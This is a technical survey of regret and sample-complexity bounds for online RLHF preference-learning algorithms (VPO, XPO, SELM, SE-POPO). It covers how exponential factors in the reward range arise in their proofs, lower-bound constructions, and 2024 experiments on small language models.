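### The three theorems

All three theorems concern KL-regularised regret and hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

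For VPO, the reward is linear in a d-dimensional feature vector of norm at most 1, and the true and estimated weight vectors have norm at most C. Rewards therefore lie in [−C, C], and the reward range is R = 2C. Let c be the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. Mei and colleagues bound the regret, up to logarithmic factors, by e^(2C + C/β) · √(c·d·T). The exponential factor equals e^(R + R/(2β)).

For XPO, the policy class contains N policies, including the optimal one, and |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V_max/β for all of them. Whole responses have rewards in [0, R]. The best of the policies played then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

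(V_max + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(NT/δ) · log²T / T).

The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, so multiplying by T gives a regret bound. To reach an error ε, the learner needs on the order of e^(4R) · (V_max + R)² · C_cov · log N / ε² comparisons. At R = 10, e^(4R) alone is about 2 × 10^17. Xie and colleagues state the sample complexity as C_cov · log N / ε², omitting the dependence on R.

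For SELM, the symbol R_max denotes a bound on |log(π/π_ref)|, not on the reward, and is written here as L. The regret is at most of order e^L · √(D · T · log(N/δ)), where D is related to the eluder dimension and is about d for log-linear policies. Zhang and colleagues credit the technique to Xie and colleagues, and the algorithm they analyse resembles XPO more than the one they tested. They equate the log-ratio with DPO's implicit reward, which is correct only when β = 1. In general, the optimal policy's log-ratios for the best and worst responses differ by R/β, so L is at least R/(2β).

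| Algorithm | Exponential factor in the regret bound | R = 2, β = 1 | R = 2, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | e^(R + R/(2β)) | 20 | 4 × 10^22 |
| XPO | e^(2R) | 55 | 55 |
| SELM | e^L, with L at least R/(2β) | at least 2.7 | at least 5 × 10^21 |

Only XPO's bound stays useful as β shrinks, so it alone also yields a meaningful bound on plain reward.

### Where the exponential enters the proof

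The VPO proof shows the mechanism most openly. Write r_t for the reward function behind π_t. The regret of round t splits into an optimism gap and an estimation error:

[J⋆(r⋆) − J⋆(r_t)] + E_{y ∼ π_t}[r_t(x, y) − r⋆(x, y)].

The KL penalty of π_t cancels from the estimation error. Since r_t maximised the objective, the true reward function cannot score higher on it, and the optimism gap is at most

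[L_{t−1}(r_t) − L_{t−1}(r⋆)]/α.

The next step is concentration. A wrong reward function can fit the past labels better than the true one only by luck, and the more its predictions differ from the truth, the more luck it needs. Suppose there are N candidate reward functions. With high probability,

L_{t−1}(r_t) − L_{t−1}(r⋆) ≤ 2 log(N/δ) − 2H_t.

Here H_t is the sum over past rounds of the expected squared Hellinger distance between the label distributions under r_t and r⋆. This squared distance is at least half the squared difference between the two win probabilities. A reward function that mispredicts past comparisons therefore has a smaller optimism gap, and the proof uses this reduction to cancel the estimation error.

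The estimation error, however, is in units of reward, while H_t is in units of preference. Because both reward functions average zero under π_cal, the error concerns the gap between a response from π_t and one from π_cal. Let K² be the largest factor by which a squared error in such a gap can exceed the squared Hellinger distance for the pairs the learner actually compares. A coverage argument then bounds the estimation errors over all rounds by

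D/(2μ) + (μK²/2) · Σ H_t

for any μ > 0, apart from lower-order terms. For linear rewards, D is d up to logarithms and comes from the elliptical potential lemma. Setting μ = 4/(αK²) makes all the H_t cancel, and what remains is

regret ≤ 2T log(N/δ)/α + αDK²/8.

The best α is (4/K) · √(T log(N/δ)/D), which gives

regret ≤ K · √(D · T · log(N/δ)).

K multiplies √T directly, and the right exploration weight is proportional to 1/K. For linear rewards, log N is also of order d, so the rate is d√T after retuning α. The VPO theorem has √(dT) because its notation hides log N along with the logarithmic factors.

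In VPO, K contains two exponentials. The familiar one, about e^R, comes from converting preference errors to reward errors at the smallest slope of σ. The other, e^(R/(2β)), arises because the two compared responses come from π_t, while the error concerns π_cal. The KL penalty guarantees only that π_t gives each response at least e^(−R/β) times its reference probability, so a calibration response may appear in the comparisons only about once in e^(R/β) rounds. The square root of that number enters K.

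XPO avoids this factor because it draws the second response from π_ref in every round. Its coverage argument also differs. The current policy may make a large error on a response while the past policies have together given it little probability. But no policy gives the response more than C_cov · μ(y), so this phase ends once the past policies' combined probability passes that level. Summed over all responses, these phases add regret of order C_cov. After the phase ends, past comparisons cover the response with at least as much total probability as the current policy gives it.

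XPO's regret bound still contains the slope factor e^R, now squared. V_max, which limits the implicit rewards, enters only as a multiplier because, when the true gap lies between −R and R, moving one unit away from it changes the win probability by at least about e^(−R), and moving further increases the change. This argument needs only one factor of e^R, which suggests that the second one in the theorem is unnecessary. Removing it would still leave a factor exponential in R in front of √T.

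The small slope is convenient for XPO's proof, but it also hurts the algorithm itself whenever π_ref is mediocre, because XPO uses π_ref as the comparison policy throughout training. VPO compares responses from the same policy, so its reward gaps tend to be small late in training, but the proof doesn't rely on this.

### Why the construction was an advance

Earlier algorithms with guarantees for general function classes required solving constrained optimization problems that nobody could solve for a language model. Xie and colleagues note that Ye and colleagues, testing such an algorithm in 2024, used a heuristic only loosely inspired by the theory. XPO's objective is differentiable and fits into an existing DPO pipeline with a one-line change. Its theorem covers any finite class of policies that contains the optimal one, without assuming linearity, and standard arguments extend it to infinite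 classes.

Without the extra term, online DPO can fail badly. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which π_ref gives the better one a tiny probability. For β below about 0.087, with constant probability every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the optimum. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The failure occurs because the learner samples only the worse response during these rounds. C_cov is at most 2 in this problem, so XPO's guarantee contains no factor exponential in 1/β.

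### Experiments in 2024

The VPO, XPO and SELM papers tested small language models of the time, with other models instead of people as judges. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is how often a language model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, corrected for length. Each figure comes from the third round of training, and the DPO column gives results for the same procedure without the optimistic term.

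| Starting model | Algorithm | DPO | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | XPO | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | SELM | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | VPO | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Xie and colleagues ran XPO for three iterations, each with a large batch of new pairs labelled by a preference model. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO 24.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, XPO scored 76.0%, DPO 72.9% and the starting model 73.5%. A model that other researchers trained from the same start, with four times as many generated responses, reached 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. After one iteration, XPO scored lower than DPO on both chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change the win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than the gain from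 the extra term. The 2025 conference version omits the experiments and describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical.

For SELM, Zhang and colleagues used about 61,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters. They tuned DPO by grid search and gave SELM the same settings. In their abstract they emphasise SELM's large gains over the starting models, which they report as 16.2 points for Zephyr and 11.8 for Llama on AlpacaEval. DPO alone gained 14.2 and 10.3 points. On six academic benchmarks, SELM's average was 0.5 points above DPO's for Zephyr and 0.2 for Llama. A very small α made SELM behave like DPO, and a large one made it less effective.

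Mei and colleagues adopted the SELM setup and took their DPO figures from that paper. VPO led DPO by 2 points after one iteration but no longer led after the second. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, its final score was 7.61, against 7.46 for DPO. They also ran simulations with ten responses and rewards between 0 and 1, averaged over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly higher regret than maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations and lower regret later.

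These tests give modest evidence that the extra term helps, and almost none about the exponential factors. R was at most 1 in the simulation, so e^R was at most about 2.7, and three rounds of batch training are too few to show how regret grows with T. The experiments also used an α chosen by trial, whereas the theorems require a value that shrinks exponentially as R grows.

### Could any algorithm avoid the exponential?

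In a footnote to their theorem, Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and state that it appears in all earlier sample complexity guarantees for this setting, offline and online. In the conference version, they add that it is a focal point of research on logistic bandits, a closely related problem in which the learner receives a yes-or-no label for a single choice. The footnote contains no lower bound. Their suggestions for future work include bounds that adapt to the individual problem, but not removing the exponential.

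Chen and colleagues turned the footnote into the explicit question of whether a sample-efficient online algorithm can remain effective when the reward range is large. They credit Xie and colleagues with raising this question and conjecturing that the exponential might be unavoidable, but the footnote is worded less strongly.

Very lopsided pairs take many comparisons to measure under Bradley–Terry, but a learner can compare good responses with each other instead, as in the three-response example. Chen and colleagues answered their question with an algorithm that bases its optimism on win probabilities and replaces the comparison policy as training proceeds.

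## Lower bounds for every algorithm and for particular ones

An exponential factor in an upper bound may come from a loose proof, so a lower bound is needed to show that the loss is unavoidable. A minimax lower bound shows that every algorithm must lose at least a certain amount on some problem in the class. An algorithm-specific lower bound gives a problem on which one particular algorithm does badly, though another may do well on it. So far, the exponential dependence on R has appeared only in algorithm-specific lower bounds. If it were intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, as Xie and colleagues wrote, it should also appear in a minimax lower bound.

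### A bound for every algorithm

Li and colleagues proved that, for linear rewards and large enough T, every algorithm has an average regret of at least d√T/(24√2) on some problem. In their construction the responses are all the vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and every weight in θ⋆ is either Δ or −Δ, with

Δ = (1/6) · √(d/(2T)).

The best response has 1/√d in each coordinate, with the sign of the matching weight, so the learner's task is to find d signs.

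Consider two problems that differ only in the sign of weight i. The reward gap between a pair of responses differs across the two problems by 2Δ times the pair's difference in coordinate i. The logistic function has slope at most 1/4, so each label provides at most 1/8 of the square of that change, in nats, of information about the sign. How much the learner can find out about sign i therefore depends on the squared length its responses have in coordinate i. The best response has squared length 1/d in each coordinate, so choosing it for both responses in every round gives a total of 2T/d per coordinate over T rounds. The proof counts information about sign i only until the squared length in coordinate i reaches this total, because a learner that puts more into one coordinate has too little left for the others and loses reward.

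Up to that point, the labels provide only about 1/36 of a nat of information about the sign. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ in terms of their KL divergence, no event is more than about 12 percentage points more likely in one problem than in the other. The learner therefore behaves almost identically in both, and in at least one of them it favours the correct sign too little. Averaging over all coordinates and all 2^d sign patterns shows that there is a single problem on which these errors add up to the bound.

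With 10 features and a million rounds, the rewards in this problem span only 0.0024, and the best response beats the worst 50.06% of the time. Any algorithm's average regret is at least 295. A learner that ignored every label and always proposed the zero vector would have a regret of about 1,180, so the best algorithm can avoid at most three quarters of that regret.

The lower bound contains no exponential because the rewards in its hard problems are tiny, so every comparison takes place where the slope of the logistic function is largest. These problems belong to the class with range R for any reasonable R, so the bound holds for every such R but doesn't grow with it. A cleverer construction could not make the leading term for linear rewards grow faster than √R, because the SI-CDB algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has a regret bound with a leading term of order d√(BT), where B = R/2.

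Li and colleagues improved Bengs and colleagues' lower bound by a factor of √d. They also cite Saha's result that showing people more responses at once and asking for the best does not improve the worst-case rate.

*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* derives a lower bound from known results for ordinary bandits, without constructing a hard instance of its own. It converts any dueling algorithm into an ordinary bandit algorithm that tries both responses, observes a numerical reward for each, and gives the dueling algorithm a simulated preference label. The converted algorithm has exactly twice the regret, so the lower bounds for ordinary bandits carry over. The construction assumes that the win probability rises linearly with the reward gap, so the curve has no flat part and κ does not appear. A similar conversion works for Bradley–Terry, because when independent Gumbel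 noise (a standard skewed distribution) is added to two rewards, the probability that a given one is larger is exactly its Bradley–Terry win probability. A comparison is therefore never more informative than two such noisy rewards, but the conversion can't show how much less informative it may be.

### VPO and the response that never comes up

Li and Yan give two examples of exponentially long stalls, one for VPO's way of choosing pairs and one for XPO's. Both examples have three responses and no prompts.

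The lower bound for VPO uses a problem with one best response, which has reward 1, and two mediocre responses, which have reward 0. The reference policy is uniform. The calibration policy, whose average reward VPO subtracts when it measures how good a policy could be, produces the best response more than half the time. The only prior information about the rewards is that they lie between 0 and R. If R/β is at least 3, then for any exploration weight α above zero, there is a probability of at least 4/(9e), about 16%, that every policy from round 2 to round e^(R/β)/2 has a KL-regularised regret of at least 1/2. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, that is about 11,000 rounds.

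VPO draws both responses from its current policy. In the first round, under a uniform policy, it misses the best response with probability 4/9. In that case, its data contain at most a comparison of A with B, so the likelihood depends only on the estimated gap between their rewards. The labels don't constrain the estimated reward of the best response, so the optimistic term determines it.

Suppose the calibration policy always produces the best response, and A and B have equal ratings in the data so far. The table compares three reward functions that fit these data equally well. The last column shows the quantity that the optimistic term rewards, which is the highest regularised value any policy reaches minus the calibration policy's average reward.

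| Reward function | Best response | A and B | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Highest rating for the best response | 5 | 0 | −0.55 |
| VPO's estimate | 0 | 5 | 4.80 |

VPO favours reward estimates that give a large advantage over the calibration policy, and the easiest way to get one is to assign a reward of 0 to the response that the calibration policy is most likely to choose. If the comparisons happen to favour A by δ, the estimates become 5 for A and 5 − δ for B, but the best response still gets 0.

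The proof needs one more step when the calibration policy also occasionally produces A and B. Another policy could then gain an advantage by giving the best response even more often than the calibration policy does, under a reward function that rates that response highly. But each such policy has a mirror image that gives A and B more often by the same amount. With the ratings reversed, the mirror-image policy gains the same advantage, and its KL penalty is smaller because it stays closer to the uniform reference policy. The estimate of 0 for the best response therefore scores highest in every case.

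The next policy gives the best response a probability of at most 1/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is about 1 in 22,000. VPO draws two responses per round, so in 11,000 rounds it draws the best response at most once on average, and with probability at least 1/e it never does. Multiplying this by the 4/9 from the first round gives the 16%. In the example, the actual loss is about 0.77 per round, or 8,500 over the 11,000 rounds.

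No positive α helps, because the likelihood is flat in the relevant direction and so even a tiny bonus determines the estimate. With a more realistic β of 0.02 and a range of only 1, the period would last 2.6 × 10^21 rounds.

This example bears on the upper bound for VPO, which contains the factor e^(R + R/(2β)). Suppose VPO's regret were at most K√T with more than 84% probability. At T = e^(R/β)/2 its regret can be as large as T/2, so K must be at least √T/2, which is about 0.35 · e^(R/(2β)). The R/(2β) in the exponent therefore reflects a real weakness of the algorithm, up to differences in how the two papers restrict the class of rewards. The slope factor e^R plays no part in the example, because the best response beats A and B only 73% of the time and so no pair is lopsided.

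### Comparisons with a poor reference policy

XPO avoids this failure by drawing its second response from the reference policy, which is also its calibration policy. Li and Yan designed their other problem to target this rule.

A top response has reward R, a runner-up has R − 2 and a weak response has 0. The reference policy produces each of the two good responses with probability 1/M and the weak one the rest of the time. M measures the mismatch between the reference policy and people's preferences (the paper calls it κ, but it is unrelated to the slope factor). For β ≤ 1 and M between 4 and e^(R/β), with probability at least 1/64, every policy from the second round up to round min{M, (e^R)/2} has a regularised regret of at least 0.01. This again holds for any α above zero and any initial policy. With R = 10 and M at least 11,000, the bound covers about 11,000 rounds.

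In nearly every round the second response is the weak one, and the first response, if it differs, nearly always wins. As long as the data contain only such wins, raising the estimated rewards of the good responses relative to the weak one increases the likelihood, and the optimistic term favors the same change. The estimates end up at the edge of the permitted range, with 0 for the weak response and R for both good ones. The learner correctly rates both good responses far above the weak one, but it rates them as equal and so produces them equally often. At β = 0.1 its regret is about 0.93 per round, far more than the 0.01 in the theorem, because half of its answers are worse than the best by 2.

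Two kinds of accident could help. The reference policy may produce a good response, which has probability 2/M per round, or the weak response may win, which has probability about 1 in 22,000 against the top response and 1 in 3,000 against the runner-up. For R = 10 and M = 11,013, about two accidents of each kind are expected over the whole period, so the chance of none is roughly e^(−4.1), or 1.7%, just above 1/64. Li and Yan's proof sets the runner-up's reward to R − 1 in this step instead of R − 2, but the 1/64 still holds because the runner-up appears in only about half the rounds. The probability is small mainly because the period is long; over the first 1,000 rounds, about 69% of runs have no accident.

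Some exponential dependence on R is therefore unavoidable for XPO's rule. By the same reasoning as before, if a bound of the form K√T holds with probability above 63/64 and M is large enough, K must be at least about 0.007 · e^(R/2), which rules out a bound that is polynomial in R. XPO's theorem has a factor of e^(2R), and nobody has closed the gap between the two exponents.

### The rule for choosing pairs, or the feedback itself?

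Both failing algorithms combine a rule for choosing pairs with optimistic reward estimates. In the example with the poor reference policy, the rule causes the failure, not the estimates. Swapping the rewards of the top response and the runner-up gives a mirror-image problem. If the learner draws the second response of every pair from the reference policy, then with R = 10 and M = 11,013, each round yields at most 0.00052 nats about which of the two problems is the true one, however the learner processes its labels. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 then takes about 8,900 rounds. A direct comparison of the two good responses yields 1.52 nats, so three comparisons are enough.

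The contrast is just as sharp in VPO's problem. VPO estimates that the best response is worse than A by 5, when it is actually better by 1. One comparison between them gives an average of 3.1 nats of evidence against this estimate, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 20. A learner that picked pairs at random would compare the best response with a mediocre one in four rounds out of nine. VPO could choose the informative comparison in any round, and people would answer it in the usual way, but VPO almost never chooses it.

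The exponential factor in these problems thus comes from the choice of comparisons. These problems alone don't rule out a harder one on which every choice fails, but the SI-CDB theorem does so for the leading term, at least with linear rewards and no KL penalty. Its upper bound has a leading term free of κ, so there can be no minimax lower bound of order κ√T. Xie and colleagues were therefore right that algorithms like theirs have an exponential factor, but wrong that the Bradley–Terry model imposes it on every algorithm.

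Li and Yan conjecture that, with a KL penalty, a learner can remove the exponential dependence only by accepting a slower rate in T. Proving this would require a minimax lower bound, and no bound of that kind is known yet.

### Does anyone have to pay an additive κ?

The regret bounds for SI-CDB and GINOP have no κ in the leading term, but they include an additive term of order κ for GINOP and κ² for SI-CDB. No known lower bound for comparisons shows that such a term is necessary. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound involving κ by Bakhtiari and colleagues, but it applies to the eluder dimension. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the usual, global eluder dimension must grow with κ for generalised linear models. Any regret bound proved using this dimension will therefore include the factor, though a learner's actual regret may be much smaller.

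The closest evidence comes from logistic bandits, where a single action gets a yes with probability σ(reward) and regret is measured by the gap in that probability. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, proved a minimax lower bound of order d√(T/κ⋆) for actions on the unit sphere, where κ⋆ is the inverse slope at the best action. The bound is local, in that every parameter θ⋆ has a nearby alternative such that no learner does well on both.

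A learner with low regret plays close to the best action nearly all the time, so it learns little about directions orthogonal to θ⋆. A flat slope at the best action makes the labels less informative by a factor of κ⋆, so an alternative parameter can be at a squared distance of about √(κ⋆/T) from θ⋆ without the learner detecting it. But the flat slope also reduces the regret from each mistake by the same factor. Ignoring the dimension, the regret over T rounds is then T · (1/κ⋆) · √(κ⋆/T) = √(T/κ⋆), which decreases as κ⋆ grows.

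When both responses in a comparison are close to the best one, their reward gap is close to zero, so the inverse slope is about 4 regardless of R. The formula then gives d√T, in line with the bound of Li and colleagues.

*Learning What to Recommend* (2026) proves a lower bound of order d/√(κ⋆T) on the loss of the single action that the learner recommends at the end. This is the earlier bound divided by T, but the proof can't assume that the learner stays near the best action, because a learner judged only on its final recommendation may experiment freely.

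The additive term in logistic bandits has a different source. Abeille and colleagues trace it to "detrimental" actions, which are far worse than the best one and almost always give a reward of 0. Their algorithm's additive term is at most of order κd² in general, d² + dK if only K actions are detrimental, and d³ for the unit ball. They leave open whether the general term can be improved. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (Mason, Jun and Jain, 2022) reduced the dependence on κ to log²κ for some problems by using a better scheme for the initial sampling.

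According to Abeille and colleagues, Dong and colleagues (2019) constructed sets of actions on which no algorithm achieves regret sublinear in T if κ can be arbitrarily large compared with T. Some logistic bandits are therefore hard for every algorithm during a long initial period.

This hardness probably does not carry over to comparisons. A logistic bandit can be uninformative because all the actions the learner has tried have very low rewards, so it sees only negative outcomes. A comparison label depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it is as informative about two bad responses with similar rewards as about two good ones. A comparison becomes uninformative only when one response is far better than the other, and then one or two labels will usually show which to drop. Finding a single good response among N unrelated ones still takes on the order of N rounds, but this is due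 to the number of responses and would also be true with numerical rewards.

Existing upper bounds support this. For A responses, no prompts and no KL penalty, Li and Yan prove a regret bound of order (A^(3/2) · R^(3/2) + A² · R) · √T, up to logarithms, with no exponential in any term. An additive κ is therefore avoidable when there are few responses. The polynomial data requirement of Chen and colleagues also suggests that exponential regret is avoidable, since a learner could spend its first rounds finding a good policy and then keep using it. Its regret would grow like T^(2/3), faster than √T, but without an exponential factor. It remains open whether a learner facing a very large set of responses can have both the d√T leading term and an additive term polynomial in R.

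## Improving the comparison policy in stages: SE-POPO

XPO stalls on Li and Yan's second example because its second response keeps coming from a poor reference policy. One remedy is to replace that policy once the learner finds a better one. SE-POPO, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, does this in stages. In each stage, an inner routine called POPO learns for T rounds against a fixed comparison policy, and its output becomes the comparison policy for the next stage. The first stage uses π_ref, and the algorithm stops after about R stages.

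### Optimism about win probabilities

POPO chooses the reward function r that maximises

L_t(r) + α · G(r), with G(r) = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))],

where y comes from π_r, the KL-regularised optimal policy for r, and y' from the comparison policy. G(r) is the rate at which π_r would win against the comparison policy if r were true. VPO and XPO have the highest achievable value J⋆(r) in its place.

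A win probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much optimism can increase POPO's exploration term. Suppose the comparison policy always gives the weak response from the earlier example. Raising the best response's estimated lead from 10 to 20 adds about 10α to a reward-based term but only 0.000045α to POPO's. Exaggerating the reward of a response that already wins nearly every comparison therefore adds almost nothing to POPO's term.

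With probability at least 1 − δ, the preference regret of a stage is at most of order

√(dT · log(T/d) · log(N/δ)) + βT · C_KL.

N is the number of reward functions in the class, d is the number of features that describe a pair of responses, and C_KL is the KL divergence from π_ref of the policy that always gives the best response. The proof follows VPO's, except that the estimation error is now in units of preference, like the evidence from past labels, so the conversion factor K disappears. The exploration weight α is therefore of order √(T log(N/δ)/d), with no exponentially small factor. The theorem as printed has roughly the reciprocal, which does not give the stated bound. The KL term arises because POPO plays regularised policies, and even the best of these wins slightly less often than the best response.

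### What one stage achieves

We can infer little about reward from this bound alone. With d = 10 and a stage of a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200. A learner that gave the candidate against the weak response in every round would have a total preference regret of only 78, so the theorem does not rule out a learner that never finds the best response.

The bound does rule out a learner that keeps giving the weak response, since each such round adds 0.5 to the preference regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner can give the weak response in at most 6,300 of the million rounds, so the stage ends with a policy that nearly always gives the candidate or the best response.

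In the next stage, this policy supplies the second response. The candidate now adds 0.23 per round whichever of the two good responses it is compared with, so the learner can use it in only about 14,000 rounds. The average reward loss over the second stage is at most about 0.06.

Li and Yan's example is similar. The runner-up's reward is 2 lower than the top response's, but choosing it adds only 0.0003 per round to the preference regret when it is compared with the weak response. Once the comparison policy consists of the two good responses, choosing the runner-up adds 0.38 per round.

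### From win probability to reward

Chen and colleagues make this argument general with a lemma that converts preference regret into reward regret. Let y be the response the learner plays and y' the comparison response. If y is better than y' by at most 1 in reward, then

r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ ≻ y') − P(y ≻ y')].

The proof has three cases. When the reward of y exceeds that of y' by at most 1, y beats y' at most 73.1% of the time. If y⋆ beats y' more than 80% of the time, the inequality holds because the two win probabilities differ by at least 1/20 and no reward gap exceeds R. It also holds if y beats y' less than 45% of the time, because y⋆ is at least as good as y' and so beats it at least 50% of the time. Otherwise, the rewards of y and y⋆ are both within 1.5 of the reward of y', where the slope of σ is at least 0.149, so their reward gap is at most 6.7 times the gap in win probability.

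The constant 20 is larger than necessary. For R = 10, the reward gap is at most about 33 times the gap in win probability, while the lemma's bound is 200 times. This ratio is largest when y is ahead of y' by exactly 1 and y⋆ is ahead of y' by 10. The bound has to grow somewhat with R, because win probabilities level off near 1 while rewards can keep rising.

The condition is one-sided. It allows a comparison response far better than the played one, because the played response then loses almost every time, while y⋆ would win at least half the time. A developer who already had a strong model could use it as the comparison policy and run a single stage.

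### Why about R stages are enough

Usually no such model exists, and π_ref may give responses that are worse than the best by R. The lemma then fails for any played response that beats the comparison response by more than 1. But such a lead is itself progress, and the proof of the main theorem counts it.

Let q be the average preference regret per round in a stage. By the lemma, the expected reward loss from pairs where the played response leads the comparison response by at most 1 is no more than 20Rq. The probability that a played response has such a small lead and is still worse than the best by more than 1 is therefore at most 20Rq. Otherwise, the played response either beats the comparison response by more than 1 or is within 1 of the best.

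All responses from π_ref are within R of the best. Each stage lowers this bound by 1 for the learner's responses and adds at most 20Rq to the failure probability. After about R stages, the learner's responses are within 1 of the best, except with probability at most 20R²q.

In the last stage the lemma applies to nearly all pairs, which contribute at most 20Rq to the expected loss. The exceptions can each cost R and contribute up to 20R³q, so the total loss is of order R³q. Since q is of order √(d log(N/δ)/T), a loss of at most ε requires T of order dR⁶ log(N/δ)/ε². Over R stages, this makes

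d · R⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, up to logarithms.

One unit per stage is a cautious estimate. If the best response almost always beats the comparison response, and the played response has a preference regret of 0.01, then the played response wins about 99% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 4.6 units.

### When R⁷ is an improvement

Chen and colleagues present this as the first sample complexity bound under the Bradley–Terry model that is polynomial in R. The bound is still large for moderate R, since R⁷ is 10⁷ at R = 10. The table compares R⁷ with the exponential factors that earlier regret bounds imply for the number of comparisons. It omits constants and all other factors, and covers R ≥ 2.

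| Algorithm | Exponential factor | Value at R = 10 | R⁷ is smaller for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGTS.CDB | e^R | 22,000 | R above about 21.5 |
| MaxInP | e^(2R) | 4.9 × 10⁸ | R above about 6.6 |
| VPO with β = 1 | e^(3R) | 1.1 × 10¹³ | every R |
| XPO | e^(4R) | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | every R |

SE-POPO's bound thus beats those of VPO and XPO at any range, but the comparison with FGTS.CDB depends on how lopsided the pairs are. If the better response wins 99.9% of the time in the most lopsided pair, R is 6.9, so e^R is about 1,000 while R⁷ is about 740,000.

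Constants shift the crossing points upwards. For R = 10, d = 10, a million reward functions and δ = 1%, SE-POPO's proof guarantees a loss below R, the most any policy could lose, only after nearly 2 trillion comparisons. The κd√T bound for linear rewards guarantees this after about 330 billion. At R = 20, SE-POPO needs fewer comparisons, about 7 × 10¹³ compared with 1.3 × 10²⁰ for the linear bound. The two bounds make different assumptions about what is linear, so these figures are only a rough guide.

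### Reward lost along the way, and the KL weight

The theorem bounds the number of labels needed for a good final policy, but not the reward lost while collecting them. In the first stage, the second response may be worse than the best by R in every round, and the first response can remain several units of reward below the best through the early stages.

For a learner that explores with SE-POPO first and then draws both responses from its output, the best moment to switch gives a two-response regret of order

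(d log(N/δ))^(1/3) · R^(8/3) · T^(2/3), with T now the total number of rounds.

The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. The KL term in the preference regret passes through the same stages as q and adds a term of order βR³C_KL to the final loss. For R = 10 and a target loss of 0.1, β must be below roughly 0.0001/C_KL, and C_KL can be large, for example 13.8 if π_ref gives the best response with probability one in a million. By comparison, InstructGPT was trained with β values of 0.01 and 0.02, and Chen and colleagues use 0.1 in their experiments. The guarantee therefore applies to plain reward with almost no KL penalty, and gives little information about training at the usual penalty strengths.

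### Linear probabilities and linear rewards

The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = ⟨φ(x, y, y'), θ⟩.

This leaves out σ, whose flat part produces κ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 bound that avoids κ by assuming a linear preference model.

With A responses and no prompts, the assumption is mild, because one feature for each pair of responses can represent any set of preference probabilities, which makes d equal to A². The assumption becomes restrictive when there are many prompts and responses.

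Chen and colleagues relax it in an appendix. They replace d with a preference-based generalised eluder coefficient, d_PGEC. This is the smallest number such that, for every sequence of policies and reward functions,

Σ_t (error of r_t in round t) ≤ √(d_PGEC · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} (squared error of r_t in round s)) + √(d_PGEC · T).

All errors here are in win probability against the fixed comparison policy, averaged over the responses. The coefficient d_PGEC plays the same role as the eluder dimension in other bounds. The sample complexity becomes d_PGEC · R⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε², which does not explicitly contain κ. But the appendix does not give the size of d_PGEC for linear rewards, and it can depend on κ in that case.

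With linear rewards, an error in win probability equals the error in the reward gap times a slope of σ. The new comparison may have a slope of 1/4 while all the past ones have slopes near 1/κ. With these extremes, the elliptical potential argument bounds d_PGEC by κ²d/16, up to logarithms. If d_PGEC is that large, the number of comparisons again grows like e^(2R).

A geometric example shows that d_PGEC can be much larger than d. In 24 dimensions there are 196,560 directions that all lie at least 60 degrees apart. Each direction is assigned to one response, and the comparison response gets a 25th feature of its own. Let R be about 20, and suppose the comparison response is truly better than all the others by 10. For each of the other responses, there is a weight vector under which that response narrowly beats the comparison response and the rest lose to the comparison response by at least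 5. The learner therefore learns almost nothing about the next response from trying one against the comparison response. It can overestimate a win probability by about 1/2 for 196,560 rounds in a row, and d_PGEC is at least 5,000 with only 25 features. In examples of this kind, the coefficient grows like e^(R/2), as long as the number of features grows in proportion to R.

The fixed comparison policy is again the cause. The 196,560 responses are equally good, but each of the mistaken weight vectors implies large gaps between most pairs of them. A few dozen comparisons among randomly chosen responses would rule out all of these vectors, but POPO, by design, never makes such comparisons.

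A bound without features avoids the problem. XPO's coverage argument works for errors in win probability just as it does for errors in reward, and there it needs no conversion by the slope. It bounds d_PGEC by a multiple of C_cov · log T, where C_cov is the coverability of the policy class. The appendix does not take this step, but with it SE-POPO needs on the order of C_cov · R⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, and XPO's theorem has at least e^(4R) in place of R⁷. For classes with small coverability, then, replacing the comparison policy does remove the exponential. (In the geometric example C_cov is about 196,560, so neither theorem is of much use there.)

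The appendix does not settle the question for linear rewards with many responses. The later algorithms of Zhang and colleagues and of Ben Yahmed and colleagues handle that case, with κ appearing only in an additive term.

### The version that Chen and colleagues implemented

POPO's extra term depends on responses from the policy in training, so each gradient step needs fresh samples. Chen and colleagues found this extremely slow with the software and hardware they had. Reweighting responses from the comparison policy instead gave very poor results. They therefore dropped the played response from the term and kept

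α · E[σ(−β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)))],

with y' from the comparison policy. The dropped part is small when β is small. The response that a reward function rates highest has an implicit reward of between 0 and β log(1/π_ref(y|x)), relative to the reference policy. The change in the term is at most β/2 times a KL divergence, and the preference regret bound survives if C_KL becomes the largest such divergence for any reward function in the class.

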